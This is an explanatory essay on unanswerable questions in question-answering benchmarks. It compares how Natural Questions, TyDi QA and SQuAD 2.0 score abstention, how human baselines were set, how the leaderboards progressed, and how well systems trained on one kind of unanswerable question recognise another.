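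Researchers usually choose such a threshold after the system has made its predictions. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019) explains that a system attaches a confidence score to each prediction, and the dataset's evaluation script then finds the threshold that gives the highest F1. Predictions scored below it become NULL. In *RikiNet*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2020) used the script to set one threshold for long answers and another for short ones.

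This means that much of the decision to abstain is made outside the model. Asai and Choi found that the part of ETC that predicts the type of answer did no better than a question-only model. They concluded that most of ETC's ability to recognise unanswerable questions came from the thresholds. An F1 score obtained in this way measures how well the confidence scores separate good answers from bad ones when there are labelled questions for choosing the threshold. That threshold may be a poor choice if the system is used where far more questions are unanswerable.

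### One annotator and twenty

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested how well people do on this measure, using the examples with 25 annotations each. Five annotations served as the reference labels. The other 20 formed a "super-annotator", which returned NULL if fewer than 8 of them contained an answer and otherwise returned the most popular answer. The researchers also scored a single annotator.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
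|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, 20 annotators combined | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, 20 annotators combined | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

The single annotator's main weakness is recall. In the earlier calculation, when *g* is 0.4, an answer is required 66% of the time, but one annotator returns NULL 60% of the time. If the annotator's choice is independent of the other five, it matches what they require only 47% of the time (0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.34). Someone who knew that *g* was 0.4 would always answer and be right 66% of the time. Twenty annotators can estimate *g* by counting how many of them answer, but one annotator can't.

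A model can also estimate *g*, because its training labels come from many annotators. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore point out that a model could beat a single annotator on this measure. It would only have to predict what a group of annotators would accept, without understanding the page any better than that person. They treat the combined score of 87.2 as the practical upper limit for long answers.

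Both human scores are also uncertain, because they are based on only 302 examples, each with 25 annotations. If about half of these examples required an answer, the standard error of the single annotator's recall is about four percentage points. A system that beats 73.4 by a point or two may therefore not be better than the average annotator.

### Two answers out of three

TyDi QA has three annotations for each development and test question, and Clark and colleagues require an answer if at least two of them contain one. Under the same simplifying assumption as before, the probability of this is 3*g*² − 2*g*³. This exceeds one half when *g* is above 0.5, so to be right as often as possible, a system should answer only when it predicts that most annotators would. At *g* = 0.4, an answer is required 35% of the time, compared with 66% in Natural Questions. The same annotator judgments about a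 page can therefore make a question answerable in one dataset and unanswerable in the other.

For passage answers, a system gets credit for matching any annotator's choice. For minimal answers, it can get partial credit based on how many bytes its answer shares with an annotator's. (A byte is a unit of computer storage, and one letter takes up several bytes in some scripts.) If an annotator marked "to the lungs" and the system returned "lungs", all 5 of the system's bytes would match, out of the annotator's 12, for an F1 of 0.59. The system receives its answer's highest score against any annotator.

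Clark and colleagues calculate F1 for each language and then average over the ten languages other than English, which they leave out because other datasets already cover it well. Each language has the same weight in the average, however many questions it has. Bengali has 334 test questions and Telugu has 2,530, so one Bengali question affects the overall score about as much as seven or eight Telugu questions. Equal weighting prevents the languages with the most data from dominating the result, but it also makes the result more sensitive to chance in the languages with fewer questions.

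Hiring 25 annotators per question in every language would have cost too much, so Clark and colleagues compared one annotator's label with the other two and repeated this for different combinations. This gave an F1 of 79.9 for passage answers and 70.1 for minimal answers. They call this a "lesser" estimate of human performance because a good answer loses credit whenever the other two annotators preferred something else. They also note that combining annotators raised the human score on Natural Questions by around 15 points. A system that scores 79.9 for passage answers has therefore matched one annotator under strict marking, and a group of annotators would probably score well above that.

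### What a system earns by always abstaining

A system that always returns NULL gives no correct answers, so its F1 is 0 on both datasets. This was deliberate in TyDi QA, where most questions in several languages have no answer. Clark and colleagues also did not want to reward a NULL just because one of the three annotators had chosen it, so a NULL counts as correct only if a majority chose it.

In SQuAD 2.0, a system earns 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question, which it does by returning NULL, and 0 for any other response. Answerable questions are scored by word-level F1, as in the first SQuAD, and the final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a system that always abstains scores 48.9. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 66.3, which is closer to that than to the human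 score of 89.5. If TyDi QA used this method for passage answers, always abstaining would score about 76 in Kiswahili.

SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions both use a score called F1, but the two scores aren't comparable. Suppose a system is given 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. It abstains on all 50 of those, answers 40 of the others correctly, and gives completely wrong answers to the last 10. SQuAD 2.0's method would give it 90 points, for the 50 correct abstentions and the 40 correct answers. Under the Natural Questions method, its precision and recall are both 40/50, so its F1 is 80. Some of the difference between high scores on SQuAD 2.0 and lower ones on Natural Questions comes from this difference in scoring.

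### The leaderboards from 2019 to 2021

The strongest system in the original Natural Questions paper joined two earlier models, one that chose a long answer and one that looked for a short answer inside it. The system's F1 on long answers was 55.0. In January 2019, a BERT baseline by Alberti and colleagues closed about 30% of the gap between that system and the combined annotators on the development data, leaving a gap of 22.5 points.

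In November 2019, a system called RikiNet became the first single model to score higher than the single human annotator on both long and short answers. It was built on BERT, but predicted the paragraph first and used that prediction to find the short answer. Most later leaders were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The table gives results on the hidden test set, except for the two human scores, which come from the examples with 25 annotations.

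| | Long answer precision | Long answer recall | Long answer F1 | Short answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 54.3 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT baseline | 64.1 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 52.1 |
| RikiNet, single model | 74.2 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| RikiNet, ensemble | 78.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 61.3 |
| BigBird-ETC | 77.5 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 57.9 |
| Poolingformer, ensemble | 78.5 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
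| Single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| 20 annotators combined | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

On long answers, every system here that beats the single annotator's F1 has higher recall and lower precision than the annotator. These systems find more of the accepted answers because they answer more often, but a slightly higher share of their answers is wrong. Someone who cares most about avoiding false answers could reasonably prefer the annotator.

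Some later progress came from processing more of the page at once. *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used windows of 4,096 tokens, compared with 512 for RikiNet and the BERT baseline. The model processes each token using the full text nearby and, in some layers, a compressed version of a wider stretch. In an experiment with a smaller model and a fifth of the training data, a comparable model with 512-token windows scored 63.8 on long answers. Longer windows raised the score to 66.3, and adding the compressed text raised it to 68.7.

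Poolingformer ranked first for long answers on Natural Questions and for both tasks on TyDi QA. Its TyDi QA scores, submitted on January 25, 2021, were 79.5 for passage answers and 67.7 for minimal answers. These were 0.4 and 2.4 points below the lower estimates of human performance. An ensemble called ReflectionNet still led on short answers in Natural Questions, with 64.1.

SQuAD 2.0 stopped being a challenge much sooner. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best score rose from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47 in March 2019, about the human level, and reached 93.01 in 2020. SQuAD's human score combined several people's answers by majority vote, so the comparable human score for Natural Questions is the one that combines 20 annotators, not the single-annotator score. In early 2021, the best Natural Questions system was still more than 7 points below that combined score on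 long answers.

Google's *User FAQ* for the Natural Questions leaderboard limits each team to one official attempt every seven days, to stop people from tuning their systems to the hidden test set. It isn't clear whether Google still accepts entries. Neither the FAQ nor Google's website for TyDi QA announces an end to submissions, but neither site confirms that anyone still processes them.

### Telling a system which questions to answer

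An F1 score measures two abilities together, finding the right passage and detecting whether there is one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues made a first attempt to separate them by testing their baseline only on questions with both a long and a short answer, so that it never had to abstain. Its long-answer F1 on the development data rose from 54.8 to 68.0.

Asai and Choi did this more thoroughly with stronger systems. They kept all the questions but gave each system the correct answer type (short, long only, or none). The system then returned its highest-ranked answer of that type, or NULL if the type was none. For Natural Questions, they used RikiNet and ETC, both within 3% of the best systems in January 2021. For TyDi QA, they used the original multilingual BERT baseline. All scores are from development data.

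| F1 | On its own | Told the answer type | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RikiNet, long answers | 75.2 | 85.2 | 87.2 (combined) |
| ETC, long answers | 75.8 | 84.6 | 87.2 (combined) |
| Multilingual BERT, passage answers | 65.2 | 78.5 | 79.9 (lesser estimate) |
| RikiNet, short answers | 59.3 | 64.6 | 75.7 (combined) |
| ETC, short answers | 57.4 | 62.5 | 75.7 (combined) |
| Multilingual BERT, minimal answers | 54.3 | 60.8 | 70.1 (lesser estimate) |

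When ETC had to determine which questions to answer, it found an accepted paragraph for 72.2% of the questions that required one. When it was given that information, it found one for 84.6%. So for about 12 in every 100 answerable questions, ETC ranked a correct paragraph first but abstained, and for another 15, its first choice was wrong.

No system could achieve this whole gain by reading better, because the correct type depends partly on which annotators labelled the question. When *g* is 0.4, the labels from about two thirds of groups of five annotators will require an answer and the labels from the other third will require NULL. Nothing on the page shows which group did the labelling, but the experiment gave the systems that information too. Better answerability prediction would therefore add less than the 8.8 points that ETC gained in the experiment.

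Short-answer scores rose less because the systems also had to find the exact words. Giving ETC the correct paragraph instead of the answer type helped about as much, raising its F1 to 62.4. With both, it reached 68.3, about 11 points above a single annotator but 7 below the 20 annotators combined. Because ETC no longer had to determine whether to answer or which paragraph to use, its remaining errors were in choosing the words. These included harmless differences such as "lungs" for "to the lungs".

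## How do they differ from questions written to be unanswerable?

Someone who types a question into Google can't know what the retrieved article will leave out. The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had the paragraph in front of them, so they could choose something it left out and ask about that.

### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired the workers through the crowdsourcing platform Daemo for $10.50 an hour. Each task covered an entire article from the first SQuAD. For every paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions that the paragraph alone couldn't answer. For each question, the worker also highlighted a wrong answer that a careless reader might give. The researchers asked workers to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. They also showed workers the paragraph's existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write new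 ones in the same style.

The questions had to meet two requirements. Each had to be relevant to its paragraph, so workers referred to people, places or things it mentioned. Otherwise, a system could recognise unanswerable questions by how few words they shared with the text. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. For "What company was founded in 1992?", for instance, the paragraph had to mention a company. If it didn't, a system could abstain just because there was no company to choose.

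One of the paragraphs comes from the article on the Endangered Species Act, an American law. It lists other laws, including a 1937 treaty that banned hunting two kinds of whale, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible answer. This is the name of a law and comes right after the treaty in the text, but the treaty's own name isn't in the paragraph.

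The plausible answers misled people as well as systems. Rajpurkar and colleagues report in an appendix that when the best of the three systems they tested wrongly answered unanswerable development questions, 55% of its answers exactly matched the ones workers had marked as plausible. When people made the same mistake, 46% of their answers did.

The researchers dropped questions from workers who had written 25 or fewer about an article, because some of these workers had misunderstood the task and given up. The remaining 53,775 questions make up a third of the training data and about half of the development and test data.

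### Kinds of confusion

Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them by how the question departs from the text.

| Type | Share | What the paragraph states | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
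| Mutual exclusion | 15% | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with at least two premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies have decided to outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
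| Other | 24% | A variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

In the first five types, which make up 69% of the sample, the question closely follows one part of the paragraph but changes or contradicts a detail. A reader who finds that part can usually see what is wrong.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every type except the mislabelled questions has an invalid premise. This fits the question about rainforests, since the paragraph describes an extinction that helped them. It doesn't fit three other questions, because someone did discover *Y. pestis*, the Fourth Assessment Report did contain a sea-level projection, and the 1937 treaty did have a name. These questions have valid premises and can be answered from other sources, much like the factoid questions that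 go unanswered in Natural Questions.

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions differently and compared them with those in QuAC. In QuAC, one crowdworker questions another about a text that only the second can see, so the questioner is seeking information, as in Natural Questions and TyDi QA. Yatskar randomly chose 50 texts from each dataset, which had 230 unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 73 in QuAC.

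| Kind of question | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Entity salad: a nonsensical mix of names from the text, or invented names | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise: the question contradicts the text | 21.3% | 0% |
| Content negation: the question asks for the opposite of what the text gives | 16.1% | 0% |
| Topic error: the text mentions the subject but is about something else | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information: the text could have contained the answer but doesn't | 16.1% | 71.2% |
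| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Yatskar concludes that SQuAD 2.0 mainly simulates a confused questioner, while QuAC's questioners mostly ask for information that happens to be missing. The three kinds in the top rows account for 59% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample and under 6% of the QuAC sample. Questions of these kinds are hard to write without having seen the text. For example, one SQuAD 2.0 question asks who *didn't* cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire, which few people would think to ask unless they had just read about who did. Asai and Choi's figures for Natural Questions fit this pattern, since only 3% of the unanswerable questions they examined had a false premise.

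Confused questions also occur outside datasets. Yatskar suggests people might ask them after receiving very complex information, and a student who has half understood a textbook chapter could easily ask something that contradicts it. SQuAD 2.0 is therefore a better model of questions about a document someone has already read than of a search for new information.

A useful reply would also depend on the kind of question. The student needs a correction, whereas someone whose question concerns missing information needs another source. *Know What You Don't Know* sorts only its sample of 100 by kind, and the dataset gives every unanswerable question the same label. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticises earlier work for treating all such questions alike. For that paper, legal experts identified why each of 573 questions about privacy policies had no answer.

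### The treaty and the DVD

Like the question about the 1937 treaty, the Natural Questions query "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" has an answer outside its context, but the two are very different in most other respects.

The treaty question comes with one paragraph, so a reader only has to find the treaty and see that no name follows. The DVD query comes with a whole article, and a reader would have to check every paragraph to be sure the date is missing.

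The words of the treaty question also show where in the paragraph to look, because "1937" and "treaty" are next to each other there. In the query, "this is us" and "season 2" match the article's title and probably much of its text, so they don't help narrow the search within it. The article may well contain plausible wrong answers, such as episode broadcast dates, although nobody made sure of this as they did for SQuAD 2.0.

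The questions are also unanswerable for different reasons. A worker wrote the treaty question because they noticed that the paragraph didn't name the treaty. The person who wanted the DVD wasn't trying to ask an unanswerable question, but Google returned a page that lacked the date.

Anyone can check the label of the treaty question in a few seconds, but the label of the DVD query depends on how well five annotators searched a long page. Other labels in Natural Questions are less certain because the page answers only part of the question, or answers it too vaguely for some readers. Asai and Choi consider this an important difference from SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are clearly unanswerable by design.

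Davis describes the same contrast in datasets of questions about pictures. In one, researchers took a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and paired it with a similar photograph in which the ground was dry. Another, VizWiz, consists of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. About 28% of the questions are unanswerable, for reasons that no question writer would have planned, such as a badly taken photograph or a recording that started too late.

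### The dispute over which kind is harder

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their adversarial questions with two kinds of computer-generated unanswerable question. They made the first kind by pairing an existing SQuAD question with a different paragraph from the same article. They made the second by editing questions with fixed rules, such as replacing a name with a similar one or an adjective with its opposite. They trained and tested three systems on each kind, together with answerable questions. The table gives the scores on development data under SQuAD 2.0's scoring method.

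| System | Different paragraph | Edited by rule | Written by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNA | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best system scored 15.4 points lower on the crowdworkers' questions than on questions paired with a different paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that automatically produced questions were much easier to recognise as unanswerable.

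A year later, Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued almost the opposite. They wrote that a system can recognise questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning", and that it is harder to decide whether a paragraph contains all the evidence needed to answer a real question. They didn't test this directly, but they pointed out that systems had already overtaken people on both versions of SQuAD. That lead kept growing, and by June 2021 the best system on SQuAD's official leaderboard was almost 4 points ahead of people.

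The two teams had different kinds of retrieval in mind. To choose a different paragraph, Rajpurkar and colleagues used the method from *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017), which relies on TF-IDF, a word-matching formula similar to BM25. For "What is the largest living subspecies of the tiger?", the word "tiger" gets little weight because it appears throughout an article on tigers, while "largest" and "subspecies" get more.

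This method can choose only from the other paragraphs of the same article. A SQuAD question usually asks about a detail of its own paragraph, so even the best of the other paragraphs may have little to do with it. Rajpurkar and colleagues noticed this problem. For Natural Questions, by contrast, Google searched all of Wikipedia for the page that best fitted each query, and the system received the whole page. The score of 83.0 is therefore very weak evidence of how hard those pages are.

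Training also makes a large difference. Clark and Gardner found that a system trained only on answerable questions readily chose wrong answers from other paragraphs in the same article. For the question "Who was Warsz?", it chose "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw, over the correct answer, "nobleman", from another paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues' systems, which were trained on similar mismatches, handled them fairly well. The same amount of training on the crowdworkers' questions helped much less.

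It helped much less only for a short time, because the systems improved. All three systems in the table predate BERT. Clark and Gardner's DocQA uses recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes text one word at a time. ELMo adds pretrained representations of words that depend on the surrounding sentence. BERT appeared a few months after *Know What You Don't Know*, and within a year the best systems had roughly caught up with people on SQuAD 2.0, so each team was right about the systems of its time.

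High scores don't prove that SQuAD 2.0 requires little reasoning, though. A system has to recognize that a service with a condition attached isn't free "unconditionally", which is a kind of reasoning even if newer models do it well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if they mean that the reasoning rarely goes beyond one or two sentences.

They also adapted DocQA to Natural Questions. They tried giving it special NULL passages to choose when a page had no answer, but it did better when they trained it only on answerable questions and withheld its low-scoring answers. The same design had learned to reject mismatched paragraphs from SQuAD articles by training on examples without an answer. Such examples didn't help here, which suggests that the pages returned by Google pose a different problem.

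### Answerability with and without the context

Asai and Choi compared the datasets more directly by measuring how often a system correctly predicts whether a question is answerable. They tested a question-only model and a full question-answering system on each dataset. For Natural Questions and TyDi QA, they also calculated how often two annotators agreed on whether a question had an answer.

| Accuracy | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
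|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question-only model | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Full system | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 78.9% | 86.9% | (none) |

The question-only model scored lowest on SQuAD 2.0. Asai and Choi suggest that the crowdworkers succeeded in making their unanswerable questions look like answerable ones. But guessing also scores lowest there, because the two labels are equally common. The model beats guessing by 13 points on SQuAD 2.0, 14 on Natural Questions and 12 on TyDi QA, so by this measure the wording is about equally useful for predicting answerability in all three. The clues in SQuAD 2.0 must be different, since it has few of the vague or broken queries that are so easy to recognise in Natural Questions. Its clues may include words such as "never".

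The context adds 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, but only 10 on Natural Questions and 9 on TyDi QA. Once the system has the paragraph, it is wrong about whether a SQuAD 2.0 question is answerable only 5.9% of the time. It may not be possible to do much better, because about 4% to 5% of the labels are probably wrong. In the two samples described above, 7% and 11% of the questions labeled unanswerable had an answer, and half of the development questions have this label.

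In Natural Questions, two annotators who have seen the same query and page disagree 21% of the time about whether there is an answer, so part of the dataset's difficulty comes from disputed labels. The full system is right more often than two annotators agree, because it only has to predict the combined label of five people.

Asai and Choi also compared each annotator with the majority, which is closer to the system's task. Annotators matched the majority 85.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 94.0% on TyDi QA. These figures are slightly too high because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority, but they suggest that the Natural Questions system was within a few points of what a person could achieve, while the TyDi QA system was almost 15 points short.

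However, Asai and Choi used a different system for each dataset: ETC for Natural Questions, the older multilingual BERT baseline for TyDi QA, and Retro-Reader for SQuAD 2.0. Retro-Reader has a separate step to verify whether a question has an answer, so some of the advantage on SQuAD 2.0 must come from the system instead of the questions. The different systems also make it hard to judge how much context length matters. TyDi QA's articles have less than a third as many paragraphs as those in Natural Questions, yet the context helped no more on TyDi QA than on Natural Questions, perhaps because the system was weaker.

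Later work often repeats the broad conclusion without this caveat. For example, *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites Asai and Choi for the view that models outperform people on SQuAD 2.0's adversarial questions, while natural ones remain difficult.

### The same models on both datasets

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, removed two of these differences. They tested the same three language models on both datasets and gave them a single paragraph each time. For an answerable query from Natural Questions, they used the paragraph the annotator had marked. To make an unanswerable example, they used the unmarked paragraph from the same article that was closest in meaning to the query. These examples are not the dataset's own NULL cases, and many of the queries do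 have an answer elsewhere in the article.

The models' prompt included a statement that a question might be unanswerable. The scores below are F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, so correct abstentions count as successes. The first row shows the score of a system that always abstains, calculated from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples.

| F1 for detecting unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions, rebuilt |
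|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 66.7 | 81.6 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 91.5 | 85.6 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 92.3 | 83.9 |
| OPT-IML (30 billion) | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The models score similarly on Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, but 69% of the rebuilt Natural Questions examples are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains already does well on them. The models beat that system by only 2 to 4 points on Natural Questions, compared with 19 to 26 on SQuAD 2.0. Long articles can't explain this gap, because every context was one paragraph.

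Faulty labels may explain much of it. Annotators for Natural Questions marked only the earliest passage that answered the question, even if later paragraphs also answered it. The rebuilt dataset would label those later paragraphs as having no answer.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used the same rebuilt examples, but with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They predicted answerability from the internal activations of two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their method was right 83% and 84% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, and 79% and 81% on Natural Questions.

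Lavi and colleagues then examined 50 of the method's mistakes on each dataset, 25 of them on questions labelled unanswerable. That label was wrong for 11 of the 25 in Natural Questions and 3 of the 25 in SQuAD 2.0. One of the 11 asks where in the body the ileum is, and its paragraph describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. Of all 50 mistakes on each dataset, they blamed the method for 34 on SQuAD 2.0 and 19 on Natural Questions. They attributed the rest to wrong labels, poor grammar, or paragraphs that were hard to interpret on their own.

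If these proportions hold for all of the mistakes with Llama-3-8B, the method clearly failed on about 12% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions and 8% of those from Natural Questions, which would make the adversarial questions harder. Samples of 50 are too small to settle this, but the result agrees with what Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2018, when they also drew their mismatched paragraphs from a single article. Rogers and colleagues observe that information-seeking questions become much more like test questions when researchers pair them with a single document that probably contains the answer. The rebuilt version of Natural Questions has neither whole articles to search nor pages that Google picked from all of Wikipedia because they seemed to fit the query, and much of the original's difficulty probably comes from these.

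## Does a system trained on one kind recognise the other?

Systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 can match people at recognising its unanswerable questions. They would be more useful if they could also recognise questions that go unanswered because a search found the wrong page. In most tests they recognise only some of these, and systems trained on mismatched pages do even worse on SQuAD 2.0. However, only a few of these tests use real queries from people seeking information, and the rest use artificial substitutes.

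### Two meanings of robustness

A system is robust to distribution shift if it does almost as well on a new kind of example as on the kind it was trained on. A developer might train a system on SQuAD 2.0 and then use it for Google queries. These queries differ from the training questions because they come from a different source, not because anyone has tampered with them.

Robustness to adversarial attack concerns examples that someone has altered to make the system fail, without making them harder for people. If Per(*D*) is the system's average score on a test set *D*, researchers measure the damage as

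Δ = Per(*D*) − Per(*D*_attacked)

A smaller Δ means a more robust system. SQuAD 2.0's adversarial unanswerable questions aren't attacks in this sense, because the SQuAD 2.0 training data contains thousands of similar ones.

### NULL as an answer at the first token

Let *s_k* and *e_k* be the start and end scores that a BERT-style system gives token *k*. Training adjusts these scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual loss first turns the start scores into probabilities:

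P(start = *k*) = exp(*s_k*) / Σ exp(*s_i*)

It does the same for the end scores. If the annotated answer runs from token *a* to token *b*, the loss is

−log P(start = *a*) − log P(end = *b*)

An unanswerable question has no answer span, so BERT's developers set both the start *a* and the end *b* to the position of the marker at the front of the sequence. Training therefore treats the NULL answer as another span to find, although the marker isn't part of the context.

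This loss depends only on the differences between scores. If the marker has a start score of 2 and the only other two tokens have 1 and 0, the marker's probability is about 0.67. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave that unchanged. The system therefore learns to score the marker above the other tokens, but it doesn't learn that every span in the context is a bad answer. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, suspect this is one reason systems cope badly with new kinds of unanswerable question.

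### Simple questions about single sentences

*Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tested a SQuAD 2.0 system on much simpler questions, using ACE-whQA, a dataset the paper built from texts in which annotators had marked events, times and places. Each context is a single sentence, and each question asks when or where something happened. The dataset has 238 answerable questions and about 500 unanswerable ones.

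Half of the unanswerable questions are "competitive", meaning that the sentence contains something of the type the question asks for. One sentence says that a woman went to Mexico after losing her seat in the 1997 election, and the question asks where she lost. Mexico is a place, but the sentence doesn't say she lost there. For a non-competitive question, the sentence contains nothing of the right type, as when "When was the arrest?" is asked about a sentence that says only that a man was arrested for his crimes.

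After training on SQuAD 2.0, BERT-large abstained on 78% of that dataset's unanswerable questions, but on only 21% of the competitive questions in ACE-whQA and 28% of the non-competitive ones. So for most of the non-competitive questions, it answered "when" with something that wasn't a time, or "where" with something that wasn't a place. SQuAD 2.0's rule that each paragraph must contain a plausible answer may be partly responsible, because it gives systems little practice with contexts that lack one.

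The size of the drop is uncertain. Tran and Kretchmar repeated the test, and so did Fu, Godbole and Jia in *SCENE* (2023). Both teams used RoBERTa-base, a model like BERT but pretrained for longer on more text. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each system abstained.

| Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | ACE-whQA, competitive | ACE-whQA, non-competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
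| BERT-large (Sulem and colleagues) | 78.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (Fu and colleagues) | 81.8 | 31.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-base (Tran and Kretchmar) | 81.2 | 57.8 | 77.1 |

The two RoBERTa systems are almost equal on SQuAD 2.0, but they differ by 26 points on the competitive questions and 17 on the others. Training the same model on the same data can evidently produce systems that abstain very differently on unfamiliar questions, and a developer can't tell from a good SQuAD 2.0 score which kind of system they have.

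Sulem and colleagues improved their system by first training it on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs that annotators had labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Abstention rose to 46% on competitive questions and 76% on non-competitive ones, and the score on answerable questions rose too. When the researchers merged "implies" and "neither" into one label, abstention rose much less. Learning to distinguish what a sentence implies from what it leaves open therefore seems to have helped.

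ACE-whQA measures robustness to distribution shift, but its questions don't come from people seeking information. The researchers generated the questions from the marked events and edited many of the sentences by hand to remove or add a candidate.

### Pairing SQuAD's questions with new paragraphs

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, came closer to the way Natural Questions pairs its queries with articles. They took SQuAD's answerable questions and automatically paired them with other paragraphs, in three steps:

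1. For each question, a word-matching search found the ten most similar paragraphs in SQuAD, excluding the question's own. This gave about 975,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained six models to tell answerable questions from a random sample of these pairs. The models were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT pretrained to fill in whole phrases. The researchers then kept only the pairs that at least two of the six models tried to answer, which left 89,432.
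3. Some of the remaining paragraphs did contain an answer. To remove these, the researchers labelled 200 pairs by hand and used them to set an automatic filter, which left 50,404.

The filter gives each pair a score based on the six models' confidence:

*V* = *c_a* × 0.64^(*n_a*) − *c_u* × 0.69^(*n_u*)

Here *n_a* models answered, with total confidence *c_a*, and *n_u* models abstained, with total confidence *c_u*. If all the models are equally confident, *V* is highest when all six answer, which is when the paragraph is most likely to contain a real answer. The researchers found the lowest *V* of any answerable pair among their 200 and discarded every pair with a higher *V*. Three experts then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and judged 6% of them answerable, close to the error rate of SQuAD 2.0.

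One example pairs the question "What is the atomic number for oxygen?" with a paragraph about the chemist John Dalton. The paragraph says that Dalton took oxygen's atomic mass to be 8 times that of hydrogen, when the modern value is about 16. Oxygen's atomic number is 8, so a system could take the right number from a statement about atomic mass. The correct output is still NULL, because the paragraph never mentions atomic numbers.

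### From SQuAD 2.0 to AGent and back

Tran and Kretchmar trained the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT separately on SQuAD 2.0 and AGent, then tested them on both. The two datasets have the same answerable questions and differ only in the unanswerable ones. The scores are averages over the three models.

| Training data | Answerable questions (F1) | Abstained, SQuAD 2.0 (%) | Abstained, AGent (%) |
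|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.3 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| AGent | 86.2 | 27.4 | 78.8 |

Systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 lose 29 points when tested on AGent, and systems trained on AGent lose 51 when tested on SQuAD 2.0. The second loss is larger probably because an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question usually follows one sentence in the paragraph closely and changes a detail, so a system that has learned to reject paragraphs about something else finds a close match and answers.

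Tran and Kretchmar also tracked RoBERTa's performance during training on SQuAD 2.0. As it improved on that dataset's unanswerable questions, the gap between its performance on those and on AGent's widened. Some of what it learned was therefore specific to the way crowdworkers write unanswerable questions.

AGent's second step exaggerates the difficulty of moving from SQuAD 2.0, because it keeps only pairs that had fooled models of the same families. The original AGent experiments also applied the method to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Six models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 86% of HotpotQA questions when each was paired with two paragraphs chosen at random from word-matching search results, but on only 59% of the pairs that passed AGent's filters. Training on SQuAD 2.0 therefore does teach a system to recognise most ordinary mismatches of this kind.

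Models trained on AGent pairs also do not learn to recognise such pairs in general. Those trained on the SQuAD version of AGent abstained on 51% of the HotpotQA version, a lower share than models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

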